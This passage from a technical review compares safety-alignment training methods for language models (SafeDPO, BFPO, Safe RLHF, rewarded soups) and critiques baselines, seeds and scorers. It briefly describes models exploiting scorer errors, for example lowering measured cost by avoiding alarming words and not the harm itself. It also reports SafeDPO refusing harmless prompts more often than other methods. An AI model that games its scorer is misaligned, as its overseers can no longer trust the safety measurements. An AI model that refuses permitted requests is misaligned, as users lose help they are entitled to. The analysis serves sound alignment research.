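C-DPO, SACPO and PD-DPO aim to satisfy the safety constraint on average, while *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) aims to satisfy it for every response and needs no multiplier. It starts from helpfulness comparisons in which each answer also has a safe or unsafe label. The method keeps a pair if the preferred answer is safe, reverses the preference if only the rejected answer is safe, and drops the pair if both are unsafe.

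Adding a fourth answer, D, to the example illustrates each case. D gives vague harmful help, with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of +1.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | C-DPO, λ = 0.377 | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, safe partial help | B, refusal | C preferred | Keep: C preferred |
| C, safe partial help | D, vague harmful help | C preferred | Keep: C preferred, with margin |
| A, full harmful help | B, refusal | B preferred | Swap: B preferred, with margin |
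| A, full harmful help | D, vague harmful help | A preferred | Drop |

In the last pair, C-DPO trains the model towards the more harmful answer, A, because its extra reward outweighs its extra cost at this λ. SafeDPO, by contrast, never marks an unsafe answer as preferred.

The margin Δ applies to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. For these, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) − Δ),

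and for two safe answers Δ is zero. Without a margin, each update starts at half its maximum strength and weakens as the safe answer gains on the unsafe one. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the values in the main experiments, updates start at almost full strength and fall to half only when the safe answer has gained 100 nats on the unsafe one.

### The equivalence proof and its limits

Kim and colleagues claim that this loss has the same optimum as the per-response constraint. The proof has three steps.

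1. Subtract a penalty C from the reward of every unsafe answer. If the reference model gives safe answers a total probability of at least δ for every prompt, then the ratio of unsafe to safe probability at the optimum is at most ((1 − δ)/δ) · exp((R − C)/β), where R is the range of the rewards. As C grows without limit, this ratio goes to zero.
2. With an infinite penalty, a safe answer beats an unsafe one with certainty under the Bradley-Terry model. The safety labels are therefore enough to put mixed pairs in the right order, while pairs of safe answers keep their original labels.
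3. The optimum already gives unsafe answers zero probability, so adding a finite margin doesn't change it.

The assumption about δ rules out prompts for which the reference model has no safe answer. Kim and colleagues consider it mild because a refusal is always possible, but the size of δ matters in practice. With R = 2, β = 1 and C = 10, the ratio is at most about 0.0003 if δ = 0.5 and about 0.34 if δ = 0.001. In the second case, the exact solution would also be at least 6.9 nats from the reference model on that prompt.

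The treatment of pairs with two unsafe answers is less convincing. Both answers have a reward of minus infinity, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives no probability. Kim and colleagues discard these pairs, arguing that the best model would never write such answers, but it would never write the unsafe answer in a mixed pair either. Dropping the pairs is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the constraint.

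A larger problem is that no real model reaches this optimum, because a network never assigns a probability of exactly zero. On a mixed pair, widening the gap always lowers the loss a little, and the final model depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the margin. *BSO* (2026), which presents a later method based on density ratios, describes the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective.

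Kim and colleagues added a margin of Δ = 10 to plain DPO trained on harmlessness rankings, which also put the safe answer first in every mixed pair. This raised the share of safe answers from 76.8% to 93.9%, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. A margin of 50 made SafeDPO less helpful, although in theory the margin does not change the optimum.

With finite data, training can also make an unsafe answer more likely if that answer appears in no pair. The loss for a pair depends only on how the probabilities of its two answers change relative to each other. Both can fall, as long as the unsafe one falls faster, and the probability they lose can go to the unsafe answer outside the data. If D appears only in a pair with A, dropping that pair leaves nothing in the data that directly lowers D's probability. SafeDPO may still generalise well from the unsafe answers in its training data, but its proof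 gives no upper limit on how often the trained model will produce others.

### SafeDPO's results

Kim and colleagues first tuned a version of Alpaca-7B on the answers in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, then trained it further with SafeDPO or Safe RLHF. For SACPO and P-SACPO, they used the released checkpoints, which had not gone through the same initial tuning. The Beaver helpfulness scores below are scaled so that the tuned starting model gets 0 and DPO trained only on helpfulness gets 10.

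| | Helpfulness score | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.8 | 89.6% | 96.1% |
| P-SACPO | 3.9 | 85.5% | 94.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100.0% |

Five human annotators found a smaller difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. SafeDPO refused harmless prompts designed to look dangerous more often than the other methods.

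Kim and colleagues then used the same settings on five sizes of model.

| Parameters | Base model | Helpfulness score | Safe by cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5 | 4.4 | 96.4% |
| 3 billion | Qwen2.5 | 4.4 | 95.5% |
| 7 billion | Llama 2 | 4.9 | 97.2% |
| 8 billion | Llama 3 | 4.3 | 97.9% |
| 13 billion | Llama 2 | 7.6 | 97.0% |

Safety barely depended on model size or family, which is encouraging for a method with one extra setting. However, every model was first trained on Alpaca-style data and the Peking University answers, so the test covers newer base models but not current chat models that already refuse most harmful requests.

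### BFPO and balanced DPO

Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO), by Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, also uses safety labels to reorder pairs, but it gives each pair a target instead of only an order. Let s be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and let y₁ be the more helpful answer. The loss is

E[(ln(π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)) − ln(π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)) − (1.5 · s₁ − 0.5 · s₂ − α)/τ)²],

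where τ plays the role of the KL penalty β. With α = 0.5, the targets for the four pairs in the SafeDPO table are 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5, each divided by τ. BFPO therefore keeps the pair of A and D, and prefers D because it is the less useful of two harmful answers.

The squared loss penalises overshooting a target as well as falling short, so the gap between two answers can't grow indefinitely. Identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier relative of DPO, has the same property, and *Suan* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce overfitting to a fixed dataset. But BFPO has no harm limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that its loss matches RLHF with one particular combination of helpfulness and safety, so a developer who wants a different level of harm has to change the constants and test the result.

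They trained Mistral-7B on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. When prompted for harmful content, the model trained with ordinary DPO gave harmless answers 39.7% of the time, the one trained with IPO 89.8%, and the one trained with BFPO 95.2%. Their AlpacaEval scores for helpfulness were 14.7, 13.2 and 13.3, respectively. IPO thus achieved most of the safety gain over DPO, and BFPO's labels and balanced batches added the rest. In a later comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Niu and colleagues found that BFPO left accuracy on MATH almost unchanged, at 74.6%.

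Balanced DPO, a newer method, adjusts how strongly each answer in a pair affects training. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute overfitting in safety training to models understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. They estimate this imbalance with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and weight the preferred and rejected answers accordingly. They report better safety with competitive general abilities. The method addresses overfitting rather than the constraint, so in principle a developer could combine it with SafeDPO's reordering.

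### What fixed data save and what they miss

All these methods can train on answers that another model wrote. C-DPO and the adaptive version of PD-DPO sample new answers, but only to measure cost. A stored preference pair may compare two answers that the model being trained wouldn't write, and it can't correct a new kind of harmful answer that appears during training.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares training on refusals written by people with training on refusals the model generated when a system prompt told it to refuse. The model assigned low probability to the human refusals, and training on them made it refuse too often and lose other abilities. Training on its own refusals made it decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

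Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a chat model based on Mistral, on a small set of its own answers. They had the model answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice each and kept about 1,500 prompts that had produced harmful answers. A safety classifier and a ranking model labelled the answers. BFPO training on these pairs raised the share of harmless answers from 62.9% to 88.8%, while DPO on the same pairs reached 74.4%. The same safety classifier also scored the test, which may inflate the scores of all the methods.

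SafeDPO's preparatory tuning may matter for a similar reason, since it makes the dataset's answers more probable under the reference model. Du and colleagues found SafeDPO clearly weaker than their own method, but they reran it without this tuning, so their comparison doesn't test SafeDPO as designed.

SafeDPO took only 23 minutes to train, however, while Safe RLHF took 9.8 hours, including the time to train its reward and cost models. SafeDPO also needs no harmlessness rankings, and its results varied less between runs. Over three random seeds, the standard error of the average cost was 0.13, compared with 0.63 for Safe RLHF.

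Beaver-v3's lead over PD-DPO is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it appears, because Beaver-v3 also had three rounds of newly collected answers and attack prompts. When Safe RLHF and SafeDPO were trained on the same fixed dataset, human annotators rated them almost equally. New data may therefore account for more of Beaver-v3's lead than PPO does. A developer could also collect new answers between rounds of SafeDPO or BFPO. This would still require much less computation than sampling answers at every training step, but each round needs new safety labels, and any mistakes in them become part of the constraint.

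## Baselines: what a method has to beat

Papers on constrained alignment usually support a new method by showing that it beats several others. The strength of this evidence depends on what the other models learned, where their training started, and how much effort went into tuning their settings.

### What a win over each baseline shows

Beating the unmodified reference model shows only that training had an effect. Almost any safety training can beat Alpaca-7B, which answers harmfully about half the time.

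DPO on a single set of labels is more informative. Training on helpfulness labels alone shows how much helpfulness a model can learn from the data, and training on harmlessness labels alone does the same for safety. Kim and colleagues used both as baselines for SafeDPO and added a third, SafeBetter, which drops every pair whose preferred answer is unsafe and then trains on helpfulness as usual. They also added SafeDPO's margin Δ to each baseline, which strengthens updates that favour a safe answer over an unsafe one. The starting model scores 0 on the helpfulness scale below, and the cost model rated 45.5% of its answers safe.

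| | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Safe, Δ = 0 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 | Safe, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.0 | 38.6% | 9.2 | 51.6% |
| SafeBetter | 9.0 | 50.5% | 8.8 | 62.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 1.0 | 76.8% | 3.4 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO | – | – | 4.9 | 97.2% |

SafeBetter is a good control for SafeDPO because the two differ mainly in how they treat pairs where the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe. SafeBetter drops these pairs, while SafeDPO reverses them. Filtering alone made the model only slightly safer than it was at the start. SafeDPO with reversed pairs and no margin was about as safe as Safe RLHF, so the reversals account for most of the gain in safety.

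The margin brings the harmlessness baseline close to SafeDPO, but the main comparison in the paper uses the version without it.

Dai and colleagues included a different control, ordinary RLHF on a single overall preference. It made Alpaca-7B much more helpful but improved harmlessness far less than Safe RLHF did. This supports labelling the two goals separately, but provides little evidence about the multiplier's effect, since both the labels and the training method changed.

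### Averaging two models: rewarded soups

A surprisingly strong baseline that takes little compute is to train one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then average their weights. Ramé and colleagues called this approach rewarded soups. Two training runs give a range of compromises, because a developer can change the safety model's share q in the average without further training.

If averaging the weights also averaged the log probabilities, the result would be

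π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(((1 − q) · r(x, y) − q · c(x, y)) / β).

Safe RLHF would reach the same model at its exact optimum with λ = q/(1 − q), because it divides its combined score by 1 + λ. In the three-answer example with β = 1, a share of q = 0.285 brings the average cost to zero. The average reward is then 1.08, compared with 1.09 for the exact solution to the constrained problem.

The small loss arises because averaging weakens the effects of both kinds of training. The soup behaves like a model trained with a KL penalty of β/(1 − q), here 1.4 instead of 1, so a fair test would train the two original models with a smaller β. P-SACPO beat a soup of this kind in Wachi and colleagues' tests, but some of its lead might disappear with that change.

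A method that can't beat a model soup, which averages the weights of two models, has little to justify its extra complexity. A win over a soup is harder to interpret, because real networks only approximate the formula behind weight averaging, and the soup may have lost because averaging worked badly for those two models.

### Seven fixed weights against an adjustable multiplier

The most direct test of Safe RLHF's multiplier is to replace it with a constant. Dai and colleagues trained models with PPO on the score r − νc, with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They then measured how often each model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness.

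Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but improved less than the model trained with Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues concluded that adjusting the balance during training works better than fixing it in advance.

Theory suggests that a fixed weight between helpfulness and harmlessness can work as well as one adjusted during training. Huang and colleagues show that constrained alignment has no duality gap if some model satisfies the limit with room to spare and training can reach any set of answer probabilities. The best model within the limit then maximises the Lagrangian for one particular value of the multiplier, λ*. Fixing the weight at λ* from the start therefore gives the same optimum as adjusting it.

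Even if the weight on cost is badly chosen, no model can have both a lower average cost and a higher reward after the KL penalty than the optimum for that weight. With ν = 2, for example, such a model would also have a higher value of r − 2c minus the penalty, which contradicts the definition of the optimum. So if all eight training runs had reached their exact optima for the same β, Safe RLHF could have struck a better compromise than the fixed weights, but it could not have beaten any of them on both measures.

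### Why Safe RLHF might still have won

The grid of weights was coarse. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the right weight is 0.377, which gives an average reward of 1.09. The smallest of the seven weights that satisfies a cost limit of zero is 0.5, which gives 0.83. With β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues used, the reward falls much further, from 1.24 at the right weight of 0.298 to 0.40 at 0.5. Averaging over many prompts would reduce this effect.

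Huang and colleagues' later measurements on Alpaca-7B suggest that the grid was also coarse in practice, because safety went from a loss to a large gain within weights between 0.1 and 2. Only three of the grid's seven weights fall in that range, and three others are far above it. A coarse grid can explain a missing compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, but not a loss on both.

The KL penalty may also have differed. Safe RLHF divides its score by 1 + λ, so its KL coefficient is effectively β(1 + λ) relative to the undivided score. Dai and colleagues give the fixed-weight score without this division. If they trained on it in that form with the same β, the effective coefficient for the model with ν = 2 was a third of Safe RLHF's at λ = 2. That model could then have moved further from Alpaca-7B and exploited errors in the reward and cost models.

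The order of training may also matter, because a multiplier that rises while the model is unsafe and falls afterwards trains the model for safety first and helpfulness later. This order would make no difference at an exact optimum, but PPO runs stop well before that. A changing multiplier also gives the developer a wider choice of checkpoints, since those from one run reflect different balances of reward and cost. Selecting checkpoints the same way for every method, as Dai and colleagues did, may therefore help a run with a changing multiplier more than one with a constant multiplier.

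The network itself may also break the duality argument. Suppose it could represent only three models, with these averages:

| | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Y | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Z | 0.0 | −3.0 |

With a cost limit of zero, Y is the best choice, but no fixed weight selects it. X has the highest combined score when the weight is below 1/3, and Z has the highest when it is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3, X and Z both score 1 and Y scores 0.87. Training with an adjustable multiplier would not converge to Y either, although it might pass through Y on the way from X to Z, and checkpoint selection could then select Y. Real networks can represent far more models than this example includes, so such gaps are probably much smaller.

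Finally, the result could be partly chance, or a consequence of measuring win rates when the theory concerns average reward and cost.

A few extra training runs could separate these explanations:

- Train from Alpaca-7B with the weight fixed at the value where Safe RLHF's multiplier settled, using the same division and KL penalty. If this matches Safe RLHF, the original grid or penalty was at fault.
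- Replay the recorded sequence of multipliers from one Safe RLHF run in a new run, without reacting to the new model's cost. If this works and the constant weight doesn't, the order of training matters.
- Continue the fixed-weight runs for longer. If the gap shrinks before over-optimisation sets in, those runs had not come close to their optimum.
- Repeat each run with several random seeds, to see how much of the gap is noise.

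Existing evidence tentatively suggests that fixed weights are good enough. Huang and colleagues trained each of their MoCAN models with one fixed weight. When GPT-4 Turbo compared models' answers with those of Alpaca-7B, the MoCAN models were safer at any given level of helpfulness than the other models tested, including Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1. Du and colleagues' best fixed weight also beat their adaptive version. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the multiplier, since MoCAN trains with DPO instead of PPO.

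A more practical advantage of the adjustable multiplier is that training can target a chosen limit in one run, whereas searching over seven weights takes seven. But the multiplier has its own settings, and Dai and colleagues quadrupled its step size and halved its starting value between the first and second rounds.

### Released checkpoints and retrained baselines

To compare a new method with an earlier one, researchers can download the earlier model or retrain it. The table shows what four papers did.

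| | Source of the baselines | Starting models | Tuning of the baselines | Compute reported | Compared at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Trained their own | Same | Seven fixed weights, with checkpoint selection for every method | Hours per round of Safe RLHF | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Trained DPO, downloaded Beaver-v1 | Same | One or two values of β for DPO | Hours for MoCAN, a guess for Safe RLHF | No |
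| Kim and colleagues | Trained DPO, Safe RLHF, MoCAN and PECAN, downloaded SACPO and P-SACPO | Same for DPO and Safe RLHF only | SafeDPO's settings for DPO, mostly original settings for Safe RLHF | Training time for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF | No |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Trained their own | Same | 13 to 18 runs per method and task | Answers per prompt for best-of-n | Yes |

A downloaded model has the advantage that its own developers tuned it, but it gives only one point on the trade-off curve and may have started from a different model than the method being tested. The SACPO models lacked SafeDPO's preparatory tuning and apparently started from the older Alpaca-7B, whereas SafeDPO started from a version built on Llama 2. SafeDPO's lead over them therefore reflects both the method and the starting point.

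Retraining removes that difference but can weaken the baseline. Kim and colleagues ran Safe RLHF with its published settings from SafeDPO's starting model, except that they cut the batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory. The retrained baseline seems sound, since its share of safe answers was close to what Peng and colleagues found for Safe RLHF with a similar cost model.

Their version of MoCAN is more doubtful. They trained it from Alpaca-7B with the official code and several values of the weight. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 2 improved the average safety score by only 1.4 points, whereas Huang and colleagues measured a gain of more than 6. At the highest weight, half of the answers were still unsafe. PECAN, which Huang and colleagues had found slightly worse than MoCAN, reached 90.6% safe answers in the same tests, though with little gain in helpfulness. The two papers used different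 cost models, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but its size suggests that something went wrong in the retraining.

The CAID paper also reports much weaker results for one-shot alignment than the original paper did. A retrained baseline should reproduce the published result under the published conditions before anyone changes the starting model or the data.

### How tuning changes the ranking

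Monteiro Paes and colleagues published results for every setting they tried on their safety and summary tasks, so readers can see how much a ranking depends on tuning. The table gives each run's largest reward gain at a KL of up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summaries.

| | Safety: worst run | Safety: median run | Safety: best run | Summaries: worst run | Summaries: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
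| GRPO | 1.886 | 2.066 | 2.117 | 0.175 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 0.918 | 1.698 | 2.084 | 0.011 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 0.512 | 1.361 | 1.690 | 0.044 | 0.218 |
| Best-of-n | – | – | 2.722 | – | 0.385 |
| Theoretical limit | – | – | 2.764 | – | 0.387 |

With full tuning, PPO clearly beats DPO on safety. But the best DPO run beats six of the 13 PPO runs, so a paper that compared carefully tuned DPO with a single PPO run could easily have reported the opposite. On summaries, the best DPO run is slightly better than the best PPO run.

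Settings borrowed from another task can be just as misleading. DPO did best on safety with the smallest β and learning rate in the search, and on summaries with the largest. Using the best safety settings for summaries would have reduced the summary gain from 0.218 to 0.105, and using the best summary settings for safety would have reduced the safety gain from 1.690 to 1.411. Both optima lie at the edge of the search range, so DPO might have done even better with settings outside it.

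The narrow range for GRPO doesn't necessarily mean it needs less tuning. On safety, its learning rates varied by a factor of 2.5, while DPO's varied by a factor of ten. DPO was also at a disadvantage because it learned from preference pairs and never used the reward model that scored the results.

Best-of-n is the hardest baseline to beat here. It reached 98% of the theoretical limit on safety, while the best trained model reached 77%. A new training method could therefore beat GRPO, PPO and DPO and still be well below what is possible at the same divergence, in which case its only advantage over best-of-n would be speed.

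### Comparing whole curves, at equal KL

One helpfulness score and one safety score per method rarely show which method is better, because one model is often safer and the other more helpful. Training each method at several cost limits or weights gives a trade-off curve, which shows how helpful each method is at the same level of safety. The methods' curves should have similar numbers of points. Huang and colleagues compared MoCAN at several weights with one Beaver-v1 model, which gave MoCAN more chances to find a good balance.

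Comparing models at equal safety can still mislead if they have moved different distances from the reference model. In the three-answer example, the exact solution for β = 0.1 has the same average cost as the one for β = 1 and a higher reward, but a much larger KL divergence. If two papers each reported one of these models, the paper with the smaller β would seem to have the better method, although each solved its own problem exactly. A fair comparison would report reward, cost and KL divergence together.

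Building on Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theoretical limit, researchers could also estimate, before training, the best possible reward for each combination of average cost and divergence. They would sample answers from the reference model and weight them by exp((r − λc)/β). They could then report how close each method comes to that reward.

### Random seeds and confidence intervals

These comparisons depend partly on chance, both in the test prompts and answers and in the random seed used for training, but most error bars cover only one of these sources. Huang and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for MoCAN's safety gains by resampling its test results 1,000 times. These intervals reflect how much the average depends on the particular test prompts and answers, but not how much the model would have differed with another training seed.

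Uncertainty from the test set alone can be larger than the reported differences between methods. In Kim and colleagues' human evaluation, SafeDPO's share of safe answers was 1.1 percentage points higher than Safe RLHF's. The evaluation used 200 answers per method, two for each of 100 questions. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −4 to +6 percentage points, so the result doesn't show which method is safer.

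A few training runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. With three seeds, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean. For average cost, that is about 2.7 points either way for Safe RLHF and 0.6 for SafeDPO.

A comparison can also be consistent across seeds but use the wrong metric. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models with PPO and GRPO, using five seeds for each, and measured the area under the curve of reward gain against KL. PPO had the larger area for every seed on both tasks, even though GRPO had the higher peak in the tuning runs. On safety, PPO's areas ranged from 4.8 to 5.1 and GRPO's from 3.8 to 4.2.

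But the areas may not cover the same range of KL. On summaries, PPO's area was above 2 for four of the five seeds. PPO's best gain in the tuning runs was 0.214, so its area over 7.96 nats could be at most 1.7. The runs with different seeds must therefore have covered a wider range, used another scale or reached higher rewards. If PPO's area is larger only because its curves extend further, it doesn't show that PPO gains more reward at the same divergence.

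## Who scores the gain: reward models, language-model judges and people

Fair baselines, equal divergence and repeated seeds don't help if the scores are wrong. Several papers on constrained alignment take their main scores from the same Beaver reward and cost models that guided training. Huang and colleagues did this for one-shot alignment, Peng and colleagues did it for RePO, and *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* does it for CAID. In CAID's test with separate requirements for harmlessness and humour, the small reward models that guided training also scored the results.

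### Scoring with the training scorer

Such a score can show that the optimiser met its target. CAID aims for a chosen gain on the Beaver cost model, so the same cost model is the right way to check whether the trained model reached it.

The score can't show that people would find the answers safer. Training makes an answer more likely when its score is good, whether or not the score is correct, so the trained model tends to give more of the answers that the scorer wrongly rates well. For example, if a cost model wrongly scores a kind of harmful answer as safe, training can make such answers more common, and the same cost model will still score them as safe.

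The share of a measured gain that is real depends on the size of the scorer's errors. Suppose the scorer gives each answer a cost of c + e, where c is the true cost and e is an error uncorrelated with c. A small amount of training against this score changes the average of any quantity in proportion to its covariance with the score. The measured cost therefore falls in proportion to Var(c) + Var(e), but the true cost falls only in proportion to Var(c), where both variances are taken over the reference model's answers to a prompt. If Var(c) is 3 and Var(e) is 1, a measured gain of 4 points includes a true gain of 3.

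A second scorer with cost c + e′, where the errors e′ are also unrelated to c, would measure a gain proportional to Var(c) + Cov(e, e′). It measures the true gain of 3 if its errors are unrelated to the first scorer's, and 4 again if they are the same. A second scorer is therefore useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. This calculation covers only the start of training, before over-optimisation can make the true cost rise again.

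### RePO's results under two scorers

Peng and colleagues measured the safety of RePO's answers in two ways. The Beaver cost model scored answers to the Peking University test prompts. GPT-4o rated answers from 0 to 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe. For RePO trained from Alpaca-7B, the shares of safe answers were 96.08% by the cost model and 72.03% by GPT-4o. For Safe RLHF, the shares were 90.58% and 51.16%.

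The cost model's safety scores are higher than GPT-4o's by 24 points for RePO and 39 for Safe RLHF, but this doesn't by itself show that the cost model overstated safety, because the two scorers rated answers to different prompts. GPT-4o's figures combine 100 of the Peking University prompts with about 420 that Bianchi and colleagues compiled. The Bianchi prompts cover physical dangers, hateful speech, controversial topics and plainly malicious requests. With separate results for each set, the scorers can be compared on the same kind of prompt.

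| | Cost model, Peking University prompts | GPT-4o, 100 of those prompts | GPT-4o, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alpaca-7B** | 44.0% | 48% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 81% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 69% | 59.5% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 94% | 72.0% |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 41.6% | 37% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 73% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 53.7% | 35% | 25.0% |
| RePO | 91.5% | 86% | 68.6% |

For RePO on Alpaca-7B, the change of scorer explains about 2 of the 24 points, and the harder prompts explain the other 22. For Safe RLHF, the scorer explains about 10 of the 39 points. These estimates are rough because each is based on 100 answers. With sampling error alone, the scorer's share could be anywhere from −1 to 9 points for RePO and from 3 to 18 for Safe RLHF. The two scorers might also disagree more on the other prompts. Peng and colleagues did not use the Beaver models on those prompts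 because they doubted that the scores would be accurate.

The narrow range of test prompts is thus a bigger problem here than the shared scorer. On the prompts about physical dangers, GPT-4o rated only 22% of Safe RLHF's answers and 49% of RePO's answers safe. One of these prompts asks for a reason to hold soda in the mouth for an hour to remove plaque.

The gains over the starting model differ slightly, because GPT-4o rated Alpaca-7B safer than the cost model did. RePO, Safe RLHF and SACPO raised the share of safe answers by 52, 47 and 37 points when scored by the cost model, and by 46, 33 and 21 points when scored by GPT-4o on the same kind of prompt. On Llama-3.2-3B, RePO and Safe RLHF kept essentially all of their gains under GPT-4o, while SACPO's 12-point gain became a 2-point loss. SACPO doesn't train against the Beaver models, so training on a scorer's mistakes can't be the only reason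 for such disagreements.

The shared scorer does not seem to explain RePO's lead over Safe RLHF either. On Alpaca-7B, RePO leads by 5.5 points when scored by the cost model, 13 when scored by GPT-4o on the Peking University prompts, and 21 when scored by GPT-4o on all five prompt sets. Safe RLHF and SACPO do switch order, but because the prompts change. Both scorers rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO on the Peking University prompts, while SACPO led over all five sets mainly because it did better on hateful speech.

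### GPT-4 and people on the same models

To check GPT-4 against people, Dai and colleagues had both compare answers from Alpaca-7B and the three Beaver language models. For each pair of answers, they chose the more helpful one and the more harmless one. Dai and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability

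1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An Elo lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 to 91%. The Elo scale is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. The table gives Beaver-v3's Elo lead over Alpaca-7B and the win rate it implies.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +244.91 (80%) | +268.31 (82%) |
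| People | +363.86 (89%) | +237.98 (80%) |

Dai and colleagues describe the human and GPT-4 ratings as almost consistent. That is fair for harmlessness, where the implied win rates differ by less than 3 percentage points. For helpfulness, the odds in favour of Beaver-v3 were about 8 to 1 in the human ratings but only 4 to 1 in GPT-4's. GPT-4's ratings point in the same direction but substantially understate the gain. Without error bars, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

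The result is weak evidence of how often people and GPT-4 agree on individual answers. If each preferred the new model's answer on 80 of 100 prompts, they could still disagree on as many as 40, because the 20 exceptions might be different prompts for each. Alpaca-7B and Beaver-v3 also differed greatly in safety, and a judge that can detect this difference may not be able to rank two recent methods that differ by a few points.

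In Kim and colleagues' 2026 tests, SafeDPO produced a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF. Its lead was 7.9 percentage points when the cost model scored the answers, 3.4 when GPT-4 did and 1.1 when human annotators did. The 95% interval for the human figure reached only to about 6 points, so the cost model probably overstated the lead, provided the scorers judged comparable questions.

### How judges go wrong

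A judge's ratings depend on its instructions. For direct comparisons, Peng and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one overall score that covered harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, with priority for harmlessness, so the win rates don't measure safety alone. On the Peking University prompts, GPT-4o rated 86% of RePO's Llama answers safe, compared with 73% of Safe RLHF's, but it preferred each method's answer in 42% of direct comparisons.

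Even when rating safety, GPT-4o is prompted to reward answers that follow the user's instructions and to expect further useful information from answers that are already harmless. A bare refusal can therefore score lower than an equally safe refusal that includes advice.

Criteria like these favour long answers. When a user asked for a baseball player's home address, Safe RLHF's Alpaca model refused in one 14-word sentence. RePO's model refused in more than 150 words, including advice about following the player on social media, a reminder to mask sensitive data and a disclaimer that a machine-learning model had written the response. If GPT-4o prefers the second answer, the preference may reflect the requested detail more than any difference in safety.

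Position is another source of bias. If a judge picks the first answer in 20% of comparisons regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly, a new method whose answers always come first will win 60% of comparisons against an equally good method. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this advantage. The judge prompts for RePO and CAID instead tell the model not to let the order affect its judgement, and CAID's also warns against length bias. Such instructions may reduce bias, but they don't measure how much remains.

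Some ways of counting wins also make a win rate hard to interpret. In *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, GPT-4o mini scored answers from CAID and one-shot alignment, and CAID's win rate was the share of questions on which its answer scored strictly higher. Ties therefore lower CAID's win rate. With a rate of 45%, CAID could have won three times as often as it lost if 40% of the questions were ties.

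A cost model can also err by assigning a higher cost to harmless answers because they contain alarming words, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* found with Safe RLHF's cost model. A language model trained with such a scorer can lower its measured cost by avoiding the words instead of the harm. If the same cost model is then used for evaluation, the change in vocabulary would be counted as a gain in safety.

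A safety score can also miss answers that make no sense. When asked how to launder money undetected, one of CAID's models replied that it was not feasible because it would be illegal, then said that people who want to launder money would use legal and established processes and should consult a financial professional. A scorer that checks only for harm could reasonably pass this answer because it gives no useful criminal advice, but the answer is false and confusing. The one-shot model with the same safety target gave nine ways to launder money, even though its average safety score had improved by 6.5 points.

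### When the preferred answer is also harmful

Scorers reproduce the faults in the labels they learn from. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues, 2024; NAACL 2025) audits the labels in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that many alignment papers use for training and testing.

The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF has about 42,000 pairs of replies, and the preferred reply in each is the one that crowdworkers found less harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues drew a random 10% of these preferred replies, about 4,200, and sorted them into three groups.

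| | Share of preferred replies | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Fails to understand, repeats the question or produces nonsense |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions |

The harmful replies were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The comparisons are still correct, since a Bradley-Terry model requires only a judgment of which of two answers is better, but the preferred answer shouldn't be treated as an example of a safe one. The audit confirms that a harm constraint needs separate safety labels.

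The exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern. The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, and only once each. They also accepted the crowdworkers' idea of what was harmful and looked for a refusal, although some prompts were innocent, such as a question about what to write in alphabet soup. The audit may therefore understate the share of acceptable replies.

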